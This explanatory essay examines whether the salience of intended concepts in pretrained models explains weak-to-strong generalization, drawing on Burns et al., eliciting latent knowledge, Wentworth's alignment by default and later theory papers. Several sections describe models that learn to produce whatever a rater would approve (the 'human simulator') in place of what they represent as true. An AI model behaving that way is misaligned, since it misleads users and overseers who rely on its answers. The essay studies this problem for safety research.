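# Does the salience of intended concepts in pretrained models explain why weak supervision works?

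## What the salience explanation says

The salience explanation is a hypothesis about why language models often end up more accurate than the labels they are trained on. Some of those labels are wrong, and nothing in the usual training procedure discourages a model from learning to reproduce them exactly, mistakes included. According to the hypothesis, a model can do better than its labels because it already formed a prominent internal representation of the property the labeller cared about during pretraining, and the labels only had to single it out.

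The best-known version comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They trained large models on labels from smaller, less accurate models, and the large models usually outperformed them. This puzzled them somewhat, because a strong model could just imitate the weak one, "since that is what we would naively train it to do". Their intuition was that a model able to write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only have to draw out an ability the model already has, which is much easier than teaching a new one. They called such concepts "salient" to the model, and left a good definition of salience as an open problem.

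### Pretraining, activations and probes

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing. The result is called a pretrained or base model. Predicting text well requires tracking things like the language, the topic, who is speaking and perhaps whether the speaker is right.

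Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples, usually labelled ones. Weak supervision is fine-tuning on labels that are few, noisy or wrong on the hard cases. The intended concept is the property the labeller wants the model to track. Benign generalization occurs when the model learns that concept even though the labels did not fully determine it.

As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. When one does, how far a point lies along the direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and pushing the activations along the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This does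 not hold for every concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects several counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The salience explanation doesn't require concepts to be directions, but it is easier to test when they are.

The standard test is a linear probe. A researcher runs many statements through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits a classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from a weighted sum of those activations. This doesn't change the model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe of this kind by Bürger and colleagues, which needed a few extra processing steps. Using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the probe distinguished unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy.

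### A rater who can be fooled

Suppose a company wants a model that answers technical questions correctly, and hires a rater to mark 1,000 answers right or wrong. Nine hundred of the questions are easy, and the rater judges all of those answers accurately. The other hundred are too hard for the rater to check, so the rater marks answers right if they sound confident and wrong if they don't. By luck, half of these hundred marks are accurate.

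"True" now agrees with 950 of the 1,000 labels, and "the rater approves" agrees with all of them. A pretrained model may well represent both, since its training text contains many correct answers and many examples of people being impressed by wrong ones. "True" is the intended concept here. "The rater approves" is a rival concept, meaning another property the model represents that fits the same labels about as well or better. On easy questions, it doesn't matter which one the model learns. On hard questions, where the company most needs help, a model that has learned the rival concept produces confident prose that may be wrong. Alignment researchers call this kind of learned rule a human simulator, because it produces the answer a person would believe instead of the one the model has worked out.

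### Three claims and how they could fail

The explanation bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

1. The pretrained model already represents the intended concept.
2. That representation is more prominent than the representations of rival concepts.
3. Training picks out the most prominent concept that fits the labels.

To refute the first claim for the rater's model, someone would need correct labels for the hard questions, from an expert who can check them. If probes, prompts and light fine-tuning on those labels did no better on new hard questions than they do with a randomly initialised network, the concept would probably be absent. A single failed probe is not enough. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representation are testable only for a named model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. They give the example of a small model that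 had learned the board game Othello. Researchers got 62–75% accuracy when they probed it for whether each piece was black or white, but 99% when they probed for whether each piece was "mine" or "yours". The first probes had missed information that the model represented under a different description. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a mathematical analysis, adds that a model can store a concept linearly without a linear probe being able to read it.

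A successful probe can also mislead. If the researcher fits and tests it only on easy questions, it may be detecting "the rater approves" instead of the intended concept, because the two give identical labels on those questions.

The second claim fails if a rival concept that fits the labels is more prominent than the intended one, by whatever measure of prominence is chosen, even if the model has the intended concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested this with pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. It treated the sun poem as the better one in every pair, then asked Llama 70B to judge which poem was better, using a method that generates its own labels without human help. The model did no better than guessing. Llama 70B can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but the question of which poem is better gives it no reason to use that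 concept. So the first claim very likely held while the second failed.

The third claim is about training. Testing it would mean keeping the labels fixed and changing how prominent the concepts are. If the model still learns the same concept, the claim is wrong, even if the first two are right.

It is also unclear how salient "true" must be to win against "the rater approves", since "true" fits 95% of the rater's labels and its rival fits all of them. Researchers at EleutherAI, a group that works on open models, suggest reading salience as a prior, meaning the weight a learner gives to each hypothesis before it sees any data. The outcome then depends on both the prior, which favours the truth, and the labels, which favour the supervisor's habits. Suppose an ideal Bayesian learner treats "true" as a hypothesis with a 5% labelling error. Each label then favours "the rater approves" by about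 0.29 bits on average. After 20 labels the rival has gained odds of roughly 50 to 1, so a prior of 100 to 1 for the truth still keeps it ahead. After 1,000 labels the rival has gained 286 bits, which no reasonable prior could outweigh. Fine-tuning is not ideal Bayesian learning, and it usually stops well before the model fits every label. Still, on this reading, more labels from the same rater make the model less likely to learn the truth.

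### Four things people mean by salience

The second and third claims both depend on what "prominent" means. Researchers have used at least four measures, and these can disagree.

One measure of a concept's salience is how well a linear probe can read it from the model's activations. Burns and colleagues trained probes on their models' final activations using correct labels. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 82% when the whole model was fine-tuned, so they recovered a good part of the ability but not all of it. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe shows only that information is present, that later layers may never use it, and that a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. They recommend training the same probe on random labels for comparison and checking how simple a probe can be and still succeed.

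Another measure is the share of the total variance in the activations that the concept explains. To compute it, the researcher runs the regression the other way, predicting the activations from the concept. If a concept scores high, the activations change a lot when the concept does, and methods that search for the main axes of variation, such as principal component analysis, will find it first.

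The third measure is how easily a prompt elicits the concept. Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompts containing zero or five examples. Prompting did poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models five examples came close to fine-tuning on many tasks. The sun poems score badly on this measure, even if a probe can easily find the word.

Finally, salience can mean how little one must change the model to make it use the concept. Burns and colleagues mention this only as a hope, but *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of parameter changes. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems,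 the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, a little over half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the lengths reported are upper limits.

The shortest of these programs mostly rely on prompts, so the last two measures overlap. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also examined a method that retrains only a model's output layer, which is close to fitting a linear probe. On the same maths problems with the smaller Olmo3-7B, it gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. An ability can therefore be hard to reach with a linear probe even when a program of a few hundred bytes is enough to elicit it. For the rater's model, it would help to compare the length of the shortest program that makes it judge truth with the length of the shortest that makes it predict the rater, because we can infer little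 from either length alone about which concept training will favour.

### Easy to read, hard to see

The first two measures can give very different results, even in a tiny network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on 32-digit strings of zeros and ones. For each string, the network had to output an easy feature, the value of a single digit, and a hard one, whether four other digits added up to an odd number. It learned both perfectly, including on strings it had never seen. Because its last step was a linear readout, a linear classifier could fully read both features from the layer just before the output.

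But in that layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Representation biases*. A plot of the two main axes of variation shows two distinct clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one. With only those two axes kept, the network was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. The hard feature still affected the network's output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann could flip the network's answer on either feature by pushing the activations along the matching direction, and the hard feature took a smaller push.

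The same networks offer some early evidence on the third claim. The researchers trained new classifiers on the existing representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were strong predictors, the classifiers relied much more on the easy, high-variance one. When both were weak, the classifiers relied on them about equally, so prominence, measured as variance, affected what they learned only under some conditions. These were toy networks, and their two features fitted the labels equally well, which favours the intended concept more than the rater's labels do.

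### What depends on the answer

Much of today's training relies on people rating a model's outputs, and those people can already be fooled. Plans for more capable systems depend even more on benign generalization. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes benign generalization as the basis of the superalignment programme, in which humans are the weak supervisors of models that surpass them. Some researchers would train on easy questions with reliable labels and hope for good answers on hard ones (easy-to-hard generalization). Others would use no labels and rely on the model's own consistency to find what it represents as true. All of these approaches need to pick out "true" rather than concepts like "the rater approves".

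Label-free methods have the least protection when another feature is more salient than the intended concept. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) concluded that these methods seem to find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent, which need not be knowledge. Having some correct labels does not automatically fix this. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested both label-free and easy-to-hard methods on data with competing features, and most of them followed the more salient feature instead of the one the prompt asked for. The paper also points out that the usual benchmarks often contain nothing more salient than truth, so we would expect the methods to succeed on them whether or not truth is generally more salient than competing features.

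Burns and colleagues raised a similar worry about their own experiments. Their strong models had probably never learned the features needed to imitate a smaller model's peculiar mistakes, so the competing concept, what the supervisor would say, may have been unusually low in salience. Human opinions and errors, by contrast, are common in the text language models train on, so a future model will probably have a very good representation of what its raters think.

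## Arguments for and against expecting the intended concept to stand out

The argument that pretraining makes the right concepts prominent is older than the experiments with weak labels. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made it in *Alignment By Default* (2020), where the intended concept was human values. He asked whether developers could end up with an AI that pursues human values just by training a large predictive model and then giving it some feedback. He put the chance at about 10% and gave separate odds for the main steps.

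### Why prediction might favour the right concepts

A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, including whatever depends on their values, so in some sense it would contain those values. But nobody could point to them. To use them as a training target, you would also need a description of which arrangements of molecules amount to someone caring about something. Wentworth calls this description the embedding and thinks finding it is the hard part. A model that predicts well must contain the values somewhere, but their embedding may still be complicated.

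The same is true of trees, yet networks trained on unlabelled images often do have a simple embedding of "tree", sometimes a single neuron or a single direction. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of everything about an object that matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to someone across the field, because noise in the air between them wipes out that information. A molecular simulation can track such details, but a neural network can't, so it keeps the summary. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he adds that once you have the right summary of a water bottle, knowing some of its small details gives you almost no help in predicting the others.

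Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. In the comments, he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does.

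Some critics accept Wentworth's argument for concepts like "tree" but reject it for values. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's 2024 post about his disagreements with the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, grants that an AI's concepts will probably match ours to some extent when they serve only to predict the natural world. The commenter considers values a harder case because they are reflective, meaning that the boundary of "good" depends partly on the mind that draws it, and an AI has a different mind. The correctness of a technical answer seems much more like "tree" in this respect, so Wentworth's argument may work better for the rater's model in the previous section than for the problem he had in mind.

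### Using values as a stand-in for the labels

Even if the simple embedding exists, any labels of what people want are at best a proxy. In the interview, Wentworth gives the example of someone who names kale salad as a favourite food. He is sceptical, because people would say that to make a good impression. A model trained on such answers would fit them best by learning what people claim to like.

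Wentworth hopes that the labels are noisy enough to be consistent with real human values as well as with the process that produced them. A learner that starts from a pretrained model could then score well immediately by using the embedding of values it already has. With luck, training would never lead it to model the people who wrote the labels, even though that would score slightly better. The model would then be using human values to predict labels that were themselves meant as a proxy for human values. Wentworth gave this step a 10–20% chance, assuming that the simple embedding exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it does gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure.

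This requires the data to fall within a window where it is good enough for values to beat unrelated concepts, but too poor to reveal the details of how people produced it. Wentworth warns that "this window may not even exist", and he expects most of the objectives people train on to miss it, because a little data is enough to distinguish those objectives from real values. Developers might find better objectives by trial and error, but keeping the models that seem to behave well selects for models that look good to developers. This is the proxy problem again, and Wentworth names it as the main way he expects the plan to fail.

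Wentworth also says in a reply that the plan fails if the system reaches the true optimum of its training objective, so it needs either weak optimisation or too little data to get there. Most progress in machine learning is towards stronger optimisation and more data.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning, restated the core of the argument in terms of sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs. Values are simpler to express in terms of features the model has already learned than in terms of raw data, so fewer examples are needed to identify them. This version does not need the theory of natural abstractions. The problem is that it also applies to every other concept that pretraining has made simple to express.

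### What people say about values

In the comments on *Alignment By Default*, Chris Leong described a rival to the intended concept. A model that is extremely good at prediction will have a concept of human values, but it will probably also have a concept of what people say about values, or several, one for each of various groups. If the labels come from what people say, these concepts will fit the labels much better than the concept of human values does, and the more of them there are, the more likely one of them is to fit best.

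Wentworth agreed and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail most of the time, even if he was right about natural abstractions. Another commenter asked why there wouldn't be many concepts closer to the labels than values are. Wentworth answered that natural abstractions are sparse, so few of them lie close together, though he wasn't ready to write up the argument. He also conceded that most simple proxies are bad enough that some other natural abstraction is closer to them than values are. For example, if the labels record what people on Twitter call ethical, a concept related to social signalling probably fits them better than ethics does.

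Donald Hobson worried about concepts that merely correlate with values in the training environment. Smiles, dopamine, presses of a reward button and money in the bank might all rise and fall with how well people's lives are going. A model could have a neuron that tracks this bundle, and no one would notice until a powerful system optimised for it and produced a great many smiles. Wentworth accepted this as a problem for training on proxies but did not think it would stop a network from forming the right concept.

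Leong also suggested finding the representations of what people say and removing them before training, because they might be easier to identify than values. He doubted that this would work, but it addresses the right problem. After this exchange, the weak point in Wentworth's argument is whether anything keeps the learner from preferring a rival concept that fits the labels better, and no longer whether the model has the intended concept.

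### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this a precise problem, using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The vault is full of sensors and machinery that people can't operate themselves. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. The danger is that they will approve a plan that ends with the diamond gone and a convincing picture of it in front of the lens. To predict that footage, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the picture would replace the diamond.

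Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the network, called a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and ask how it will answer in situations where people can't be sure.

It could learn to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's account of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". Or it could learn to be the human simulator from the previous section, which would answer with whatever a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) compares the two on a pair of cases with identical footage. In the first the diamond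 is safe, and in the second a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator answers "yes, it's still there" in both cases, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

The human simulator fits the training labels perfectly because the labels are what people concluded from the footage. The direct translator fits them equally well only if the labellers never make a mistake in training. If they make even one, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the translator.

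Better labels don't obviously help. Suppose the labeller is the person who operated the machinery and so knows about the tampering. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer now makes errors, but one that simulates a more thorough and better-informed human does not. Christiano and colleagues then use AI assistants to improve the labellers' understanding, but after each improvement they can describe a new human simulator that still matches the labels, at least in the worst case.

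Something other than fit, such as salience, therefore has to break the tie. Preferring the simpler reporter may well favour the translator when the predictor is small, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. But the translator's size grows with the gap between the predictor's concepts and ours, while the human simulator's size depends only on the human. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or quantum fields, the translator could need a very long description to get from those to "three people are in the room".

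Christiano and colleagues give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The imaginary humans see only coarse counts of live cells, from which they infer objects that move, flicker or stay still. A reporter that translates from cells to objects has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects, whereas a reporter that simulates the humans only has to store how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. The human simulator is therefore simpler when the objects are large enough.

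With language models, the human simulator may have another advantage. Christiano and colleagues think that if the predictor already has a good model of people, a reporter trained jointly with it will almost inevitably reuse that model. They set this case aside because they wanted counterexamples that also apply to systems with no model of people, but it may apply to language models, which are pretrained to predict what people write.

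These arguments don't show that a real model will learn the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center rejects any proposal once someone can describe one plausible case where it fails, which is a very strict standard. In early 2022 it offered prizes for proposals that could overcome the known counterexamples. It received 197 submissions and paid out $274,000, but still found a counterexample to every main family of ideas. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers change when the true state of the world changes. But a human simulator can satisfy this by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the stories a person would find believable. This counterexample works only if simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating. The salience explanation in effect assumes that actual language models don't meet this condition.

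### Whether there are only a few candidates

Collin Burns, who later led the OpenAI study of weak supervision, made a more optimistic case in 2022, just after publishing contrast-consistent search, a method for finding truth in a model's activations without labels. Like Wentworth, Burns starts from prediction, but applies the argument to truth. If a passage has been accurate so far, the next sentence will probably be accurate too, so tracking whether the text is true helps a model predict what comes next. Truth also has an unusual structure, because the negation of a true statement is false, and few other features of a text have this property.

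Burns hypothesized that a model will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. For any given sentence, it might be useful for the model to represent whether the sentence is true and whether people would think so, but it is rarely useful to represent whether Bill Gates would think so. Burns also hypothesized that researchers can list these features by finding one, then looking for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on, and that the list will include what the model itself takes to be true. He expected this to leave between one and three bits of uncertainty, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or about a thousand candidates, would be manageable.

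Finally, researchers can identify the right candidate without labels by looking at questions that a superhuman model can answer but humans can't. On those questions, the feature for "what people would say" should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for what the model represents as true should give one near 0% or 100%.

This last test works only when people recognize that they don't know the answer. The rater in the previous section either didn't recognize this or marked the hard answers anyway. A feature that tracked this rater would be as decisive on the hard questions as one that tracked the truth, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

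Burns guessed that today's models might represent only something like "what a human would say is true", in which case experiments on them reveal little about whether that feature can be separated from the truth. He gave a 75–80% chance that future models will represent the truth in a usable way, mostly because developers might easily be able to modify a model to do so. A respondent thought the odds were better than even, but argued that Burns should have compared how simple it is to read off "report the truth" and "give whatever answer scores best". The respondent reasoned that if truth is a direction in the activations, "report the truth" is much simpler, and ordinary supervised training would probably find it as well.

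Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind disagreed with the claim that there are only a few candidates. They worry about models that drive very capable agents, which will need to simulate many other agents, including very capable ones. A network can store far more concepts than it has dimensions, so it has room for these simulations. They also see no reason for it to store a simulated agent's knowledge differently from its own. A consistency test can't separate the two, because a simulated agent's beliefs are consistent too.

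The simulated agents also don't have to be human, which undermines Burns's test on superhuman questions. The researchers' most awkward example is a simulated agent almost identical to the model itself, but wrong about the question being asked. This example is less contrived than it sounds, because people often ask themselves "what would I expect to see if I were wrong about this?", and answering requires them to temporarily model a world in which they are wrong.

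The group had no solid evidence for this. Their attempts to show a label-free method recovering a simulated speaker's mistaken beliefs gave inconsistent results, though most of them remained over 90% confident in the idea. They also thought it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge in some distinctive way, and said that a demonstration of this would change their minds.

### Whether a base model has beliefs at all

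One commenter on the DeepMind group's findings went further, arguing that a base model learns to imitate whatever process produced the text, whether that was one author, a group of Wikipedia editors or a fictional character. On this view, the model has no hidden beliefs of its own to discover, only the speakers it simulates. The closest thing to such beliefs would be an overall assessment of the evidence in the training text, which the model adjusts to suit whoever is speaking. If that is right, "true" and "what people say" differ much less inside a base model than the salience explanation requires.

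Another commenter replied with a story in which children go to the kitchen to eat the cookies their mom baked, not knowing that their dad has already eaten them all. To predict that the children will find no cookies, a model has to keep track of where the cookies are separately from what the children believe. The commenter added that it is more efficient to have one account of reality and treat each lie, mistake or fantasy as a small departure from it, since even in a fantasy novel water is wet and fire burns.

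This argument seems right, and it is probably the best reason to expect truth to be prominent in a pretrained model, since the facts constrain almost every text while any one speaker appears in only some. The argument is weaker for questions whose answers the training text never reveals. In the children's case, the text reveals the answer when they open the kitchen door and discover that they were wrong. But if everyone who wrote about a hard technical question made the same mistake, and nothing later in the text exposed it, treating the mistake as fact would not increase a model's pretraining loss. The questions a rater finds hardest may be of this kind.

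### How long a head start lasts

These disputes are all about how much easier the intended concept is to learn than its rivals, and how much better the rivals fit the labels. The Bayesian example in the previous section compared these two quantities for a single rater. The illustration below, also with invented numbers, varies the size of the intended concept's advantage and the kind of errors in the labels.

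Suppose a learner chooses the concept that gives the shortest total description of the labels. The description uses a fixed number of bits to specify the concept, and more bits to record which labels the concept gets wrong. If the concept is wrong on a fraction *e* of the labels, an efficient code for the errors takes h(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) bits per label. In this model, a concept is salient if it takes few bits to specify.

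Suppose "true" disagrees with 10% of the labels and "the rater approves" matches all of them. Encoding the labels using "true" then takes about 0.47 more bits per label. If the rater's habits take 200 more bits to specify than "true" does, "true" gives the shorter total description for up to about 426 labels. If the difference is 20 bits, that limit falls to about 43 labels.

Both figures are smaller than most training sets. A 20-bit head start already means prior odds of about a million to one, which is a lot to expect if the model represents both concepts well. A 200-bit gap is easier to believe when the learner would have to build the rival concept largely from scratch, as may have been the case in the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

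Wentworth's window can disappear when a third concept is added. Suppose "sounds fluent" takes 20 fewer bits to specify than "true" but mispredicts 30% of the labels.

| Concept | Bits to specify, relative to "true" | Labels it gets wrong | Bits per label for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds fluent | −20 | 30% | 0.88 |
| True | 0 | 10% | 0.47 |
| The rater approves | +20 or +200 | 0% | 0 |

Truth overtakes fluency after 49 labels. If the rater concept requires 200 more bits than truth, the learner picks truth in a window from then until about label 426. If it requires only 20 more bits, the rater concept overtakes truth at label 43, before truth has overtaken fluency. The learner then goes straight from fluency to the rater's approval, and no amount of data leads it to learn what the company wanted.

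If truth starts with an advantage over the rater concept, cleaner labels make that advantage last longer. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that do most to push the reporter towards the human simulator. If measures like these cut truth's error rate on the labels from 10% to 1%, its disadvantage falls to about 0.08 bits per label, and a 20-bit head start lasts for roughly 250 labels instead of 43. With no errors, the head start lasts forever. But if the rater concept has the head start, even perfect labels don't help, because truth never fits them better than the rater concept does.

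The kind of error also matters a lot. Suppose the wrong 10% of labels come from a rater's random slips in marking. No concept can predict the slips, so "the rater approves", understood as what the rater meant to mark, is wrong on the same 10% as "true". More labels therefore don't favour either concept, and "true" keeps its initial advantage. The learner could memorise each slip, but that takes as many bits as it saves.

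Real raters presumably fall somewhere in between. If the rater concept predicts half of the mistakes, and so mismatches 5% of the labels, truth loses about 0.18 bits per label and a 200-bit head start lasts about 1,100 labels. The overall error rate of the labels is therefore a poor guide to the danger, since two raters who are wrong equally often can teach a model quite different things. The rater in the previous section is the more dangerous kind, because how confident an answer sounds predicts every mistake.

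## Mathematical models of learning from flawed labels

The learner in the previous section settles on one concept at a time, but a neural network can learn several at once, at different speeds. This is because gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts all the parameters together in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on the labels fastest.

### Two features learned at different speeds

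Suppose a rater's score for an answer is the sum of how true the answer is and how well it suits the rater's tastes, which we call "rater bias". Suppose also that a pretrained model represents truth and rater bias as two directions in its activations, that these directions are at right angles, and that the two features are uncorrelated. Training then only has to find a weight for each feature. The activations have variance 10 along the truth direction and variance 1 along the rater bias direction, so truth is more salient in the sense that it explains more of the variance.

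If training minimises squared error, gradient descent learns each weight at a rate proportional to that feature's variance. After training time *t*, the model has learned a share 1 − exp(−variance × *t*) of each weight. At time 0.3 it has learned 95% of the weight on truth and 26% of the weight on rater bias. By time 3 it has also learned 95% of the weight on bias, and with unlimited training it reproduces the rater's scores exactly.

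To see how much early stopping helps, suppose truth accounts for four times as much of the variation in the scores as bias does. If we set truth's contribution to 1, bias contributes 0.25, which is the squared error of the rater's scores.

| Variances | Training time | Truth learned | Bias learned | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 10, bias 1 | 0.3 | 95% | 26% | 0.019 |
| Truth 10, bias 1 | 3 | 100% | 95% | 0.226 |
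| Truth 1, bias 10 | 0.3 | 26% | 95% | 0.775 |
| Truth 1, bias 10 | 3 | 95% | 100% | 0.252 |

When truth is the more salient feature, stopping training at 0.3 cuts the error to less than a tenth of the rater's. With the variances swapped, the model's error is never lower than the rater's, no matter when training stops. If the variances are equal, the error can fall to 0.20, but only because both weights are too small by the same proportion, so the model still ranks answers exactly as the rater does. The model can rank answers better than the rater only if truth is the more salient feature.

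The example just assumes that it is. The theorems below are more interesting where they derive something like this from other assumptions.

### Where a weak teacher's errors end up

In most of the theory, a strong model (the student) learns from labels predicted by a weaker model (the teacher). The aim is to explain why the student can outperform the teacher, as it did in OpenAI's experiments.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) obtains the same learning curve as the toy example. The teacher and student are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The student has infinitely many neurons. The teacher has a limited number, which is its only source of error because it is given the best possible output weights. The student then learns each component of the teacher's predictions at a speed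 set by an eigenvalue, which has the same role as variance in the toy example.

Oliveira and Paquette derive that the teacher's mistakes concentrate on the components where it runs out of capacity, which have small eigenvalues. A target that the teacher can represent lies on components with larger eigenvalues, so there is a window of stopping times in which the student has learned the target but not yet the mistakes. If the target has size 1, the student's error can at best fall to the square of the teacher's, for example to 0.01 when the teacher's error is 0.1. If part of the target is beyond the teacher's capacity, stopping early improves the error by at most a constant factor, because the labels contain almost no information about that part. The results rest on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette assume and check by simulation.

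This explains why a model might learn the truth before it learns the errors in its labels, but only for one kind of error. A teacher with too few neurons gets wrong the details that are hard for every network of this type to learn, but a human rater who prefers confident answers makes mistakes that may be very easy for a language model to learn.

Early stopping isn't essential either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and student that are identical linear models, both trained to convergence. The student still outperforms the teacher if the teacher labels an intermediate number of examples for it. With too few, the student misses the signal, and with too many, it inherits the teacher's noise. The paper cites a large study by Busbridge and colleagues of language models trained on other models' outputs, in which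 adding more teacher labels eventually removed the gain.

### Errors the student cannot express

A student can also avoid a mistake because it has no way to represent it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the squared error that remains between the student and the teacher's labels after training. The student improves on the teacher by at least as much as it fails to copy.

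The proof treats every function as a point, with the squared distance between two functions equal to the average squared difference in their outputs. The functions the student can compute form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays in the set. Training moves the student to the point in this set nearest the teacher. If the truth is also in the set, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the result follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

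In the toy example, how much the student improves on the rater depends on what the student can represent. If the pretrained model has a direction for truth but none for rater bias, full training leaves a misfit of 0.25, and the model's error is zero, compared with the rater's 0.25. If it has a direction for both, the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The theorem assumes squared error, a fixed representation and a student that can express the true function exactly. Charikar and colleagues relax the last condition, which adds some error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in classification, the student's improvement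 is at most a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the teacher. Training on the teacher's labels reduces that disagreement, and so lowers the limit on improvement.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, replace the inequality with an exact formula for students that fit a linear function to fixed features. The student inherits all of the teacher's error that its features can express and none of the rest. In their example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The sets differ only in whether their largest errors lie in directions the student represents. A company choosing between raters may therefore do better with the less accurate one if the model's features can't express that rater's mistakes.

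Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data can't determine whether training on a supervisor's labels will reduce or increase error. They construct two worlds with identical inputs, supervisors and trained students. In one, training on a given supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3, and in the other, it increases the error by 1. Distinguishing the two worlds requires correct labels, but the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student's representation.

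### What the weak model misses and the strong model has

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) uses the representations of both models to explain the teacher's errors, which the work above leaves unexplained. It treats the main directions of variation in each model's representations as what that model captures well. The weak teacher learns from correct labels, so its errors come from whatever its main directions fail to capture. The strong student repeats the part of those errors that its own main directions can express, so the errors that persist involve what the student captures well and the teacher does not.

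Xue and colleagues work through a small example. The strong model has a clean feature for the correct label. The weak model has only a noisy version, 60% signal and 40% noise by variance. After training, the weak model's squared error is 0.40, which splits into two parts:

- 0.16 comes from predictions that are too timid, because the weak model shrinks them to allow for the noise. The strong model can express "the right answer, but smaller", so it copies this part.
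- 0.24 comes from the noise itself. The strong model has no main direction for it, so this part doesn't affect its predictions on new data.

The student's error is therefore 0.16, even though it fits the weak model's labels almost perfectly on the training examples. It memorises the noise in those labels using many tiny, unrelated features whose effects cancel out on other examples.

A rival concept would also do its damage in that 0.24. Suppose the strong model also has a clean feature for the noise, as a language model might for a rater's tastes. Xue and colleagues' formula then gives a student error of 0.40, the same as the teacher's. The student's improvement in the example therefore depends on its lacking a clean feature for the noise that misled the teacher.

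Xue and colleagues tested the theory by computing, without labels, how much of the strong model's main directions the weak model's main directions miss, and comparing this with the student's error after training. They did this with 150 small transformers that predicted the properties of molecules, and with 52 language models on language tasks. In some of the language experiments they fine-tuned all of Qwen-7B on labels from 28 smaller models, which goes well beyond the linear theory. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all of these experiments, though it has four adjustable settings.

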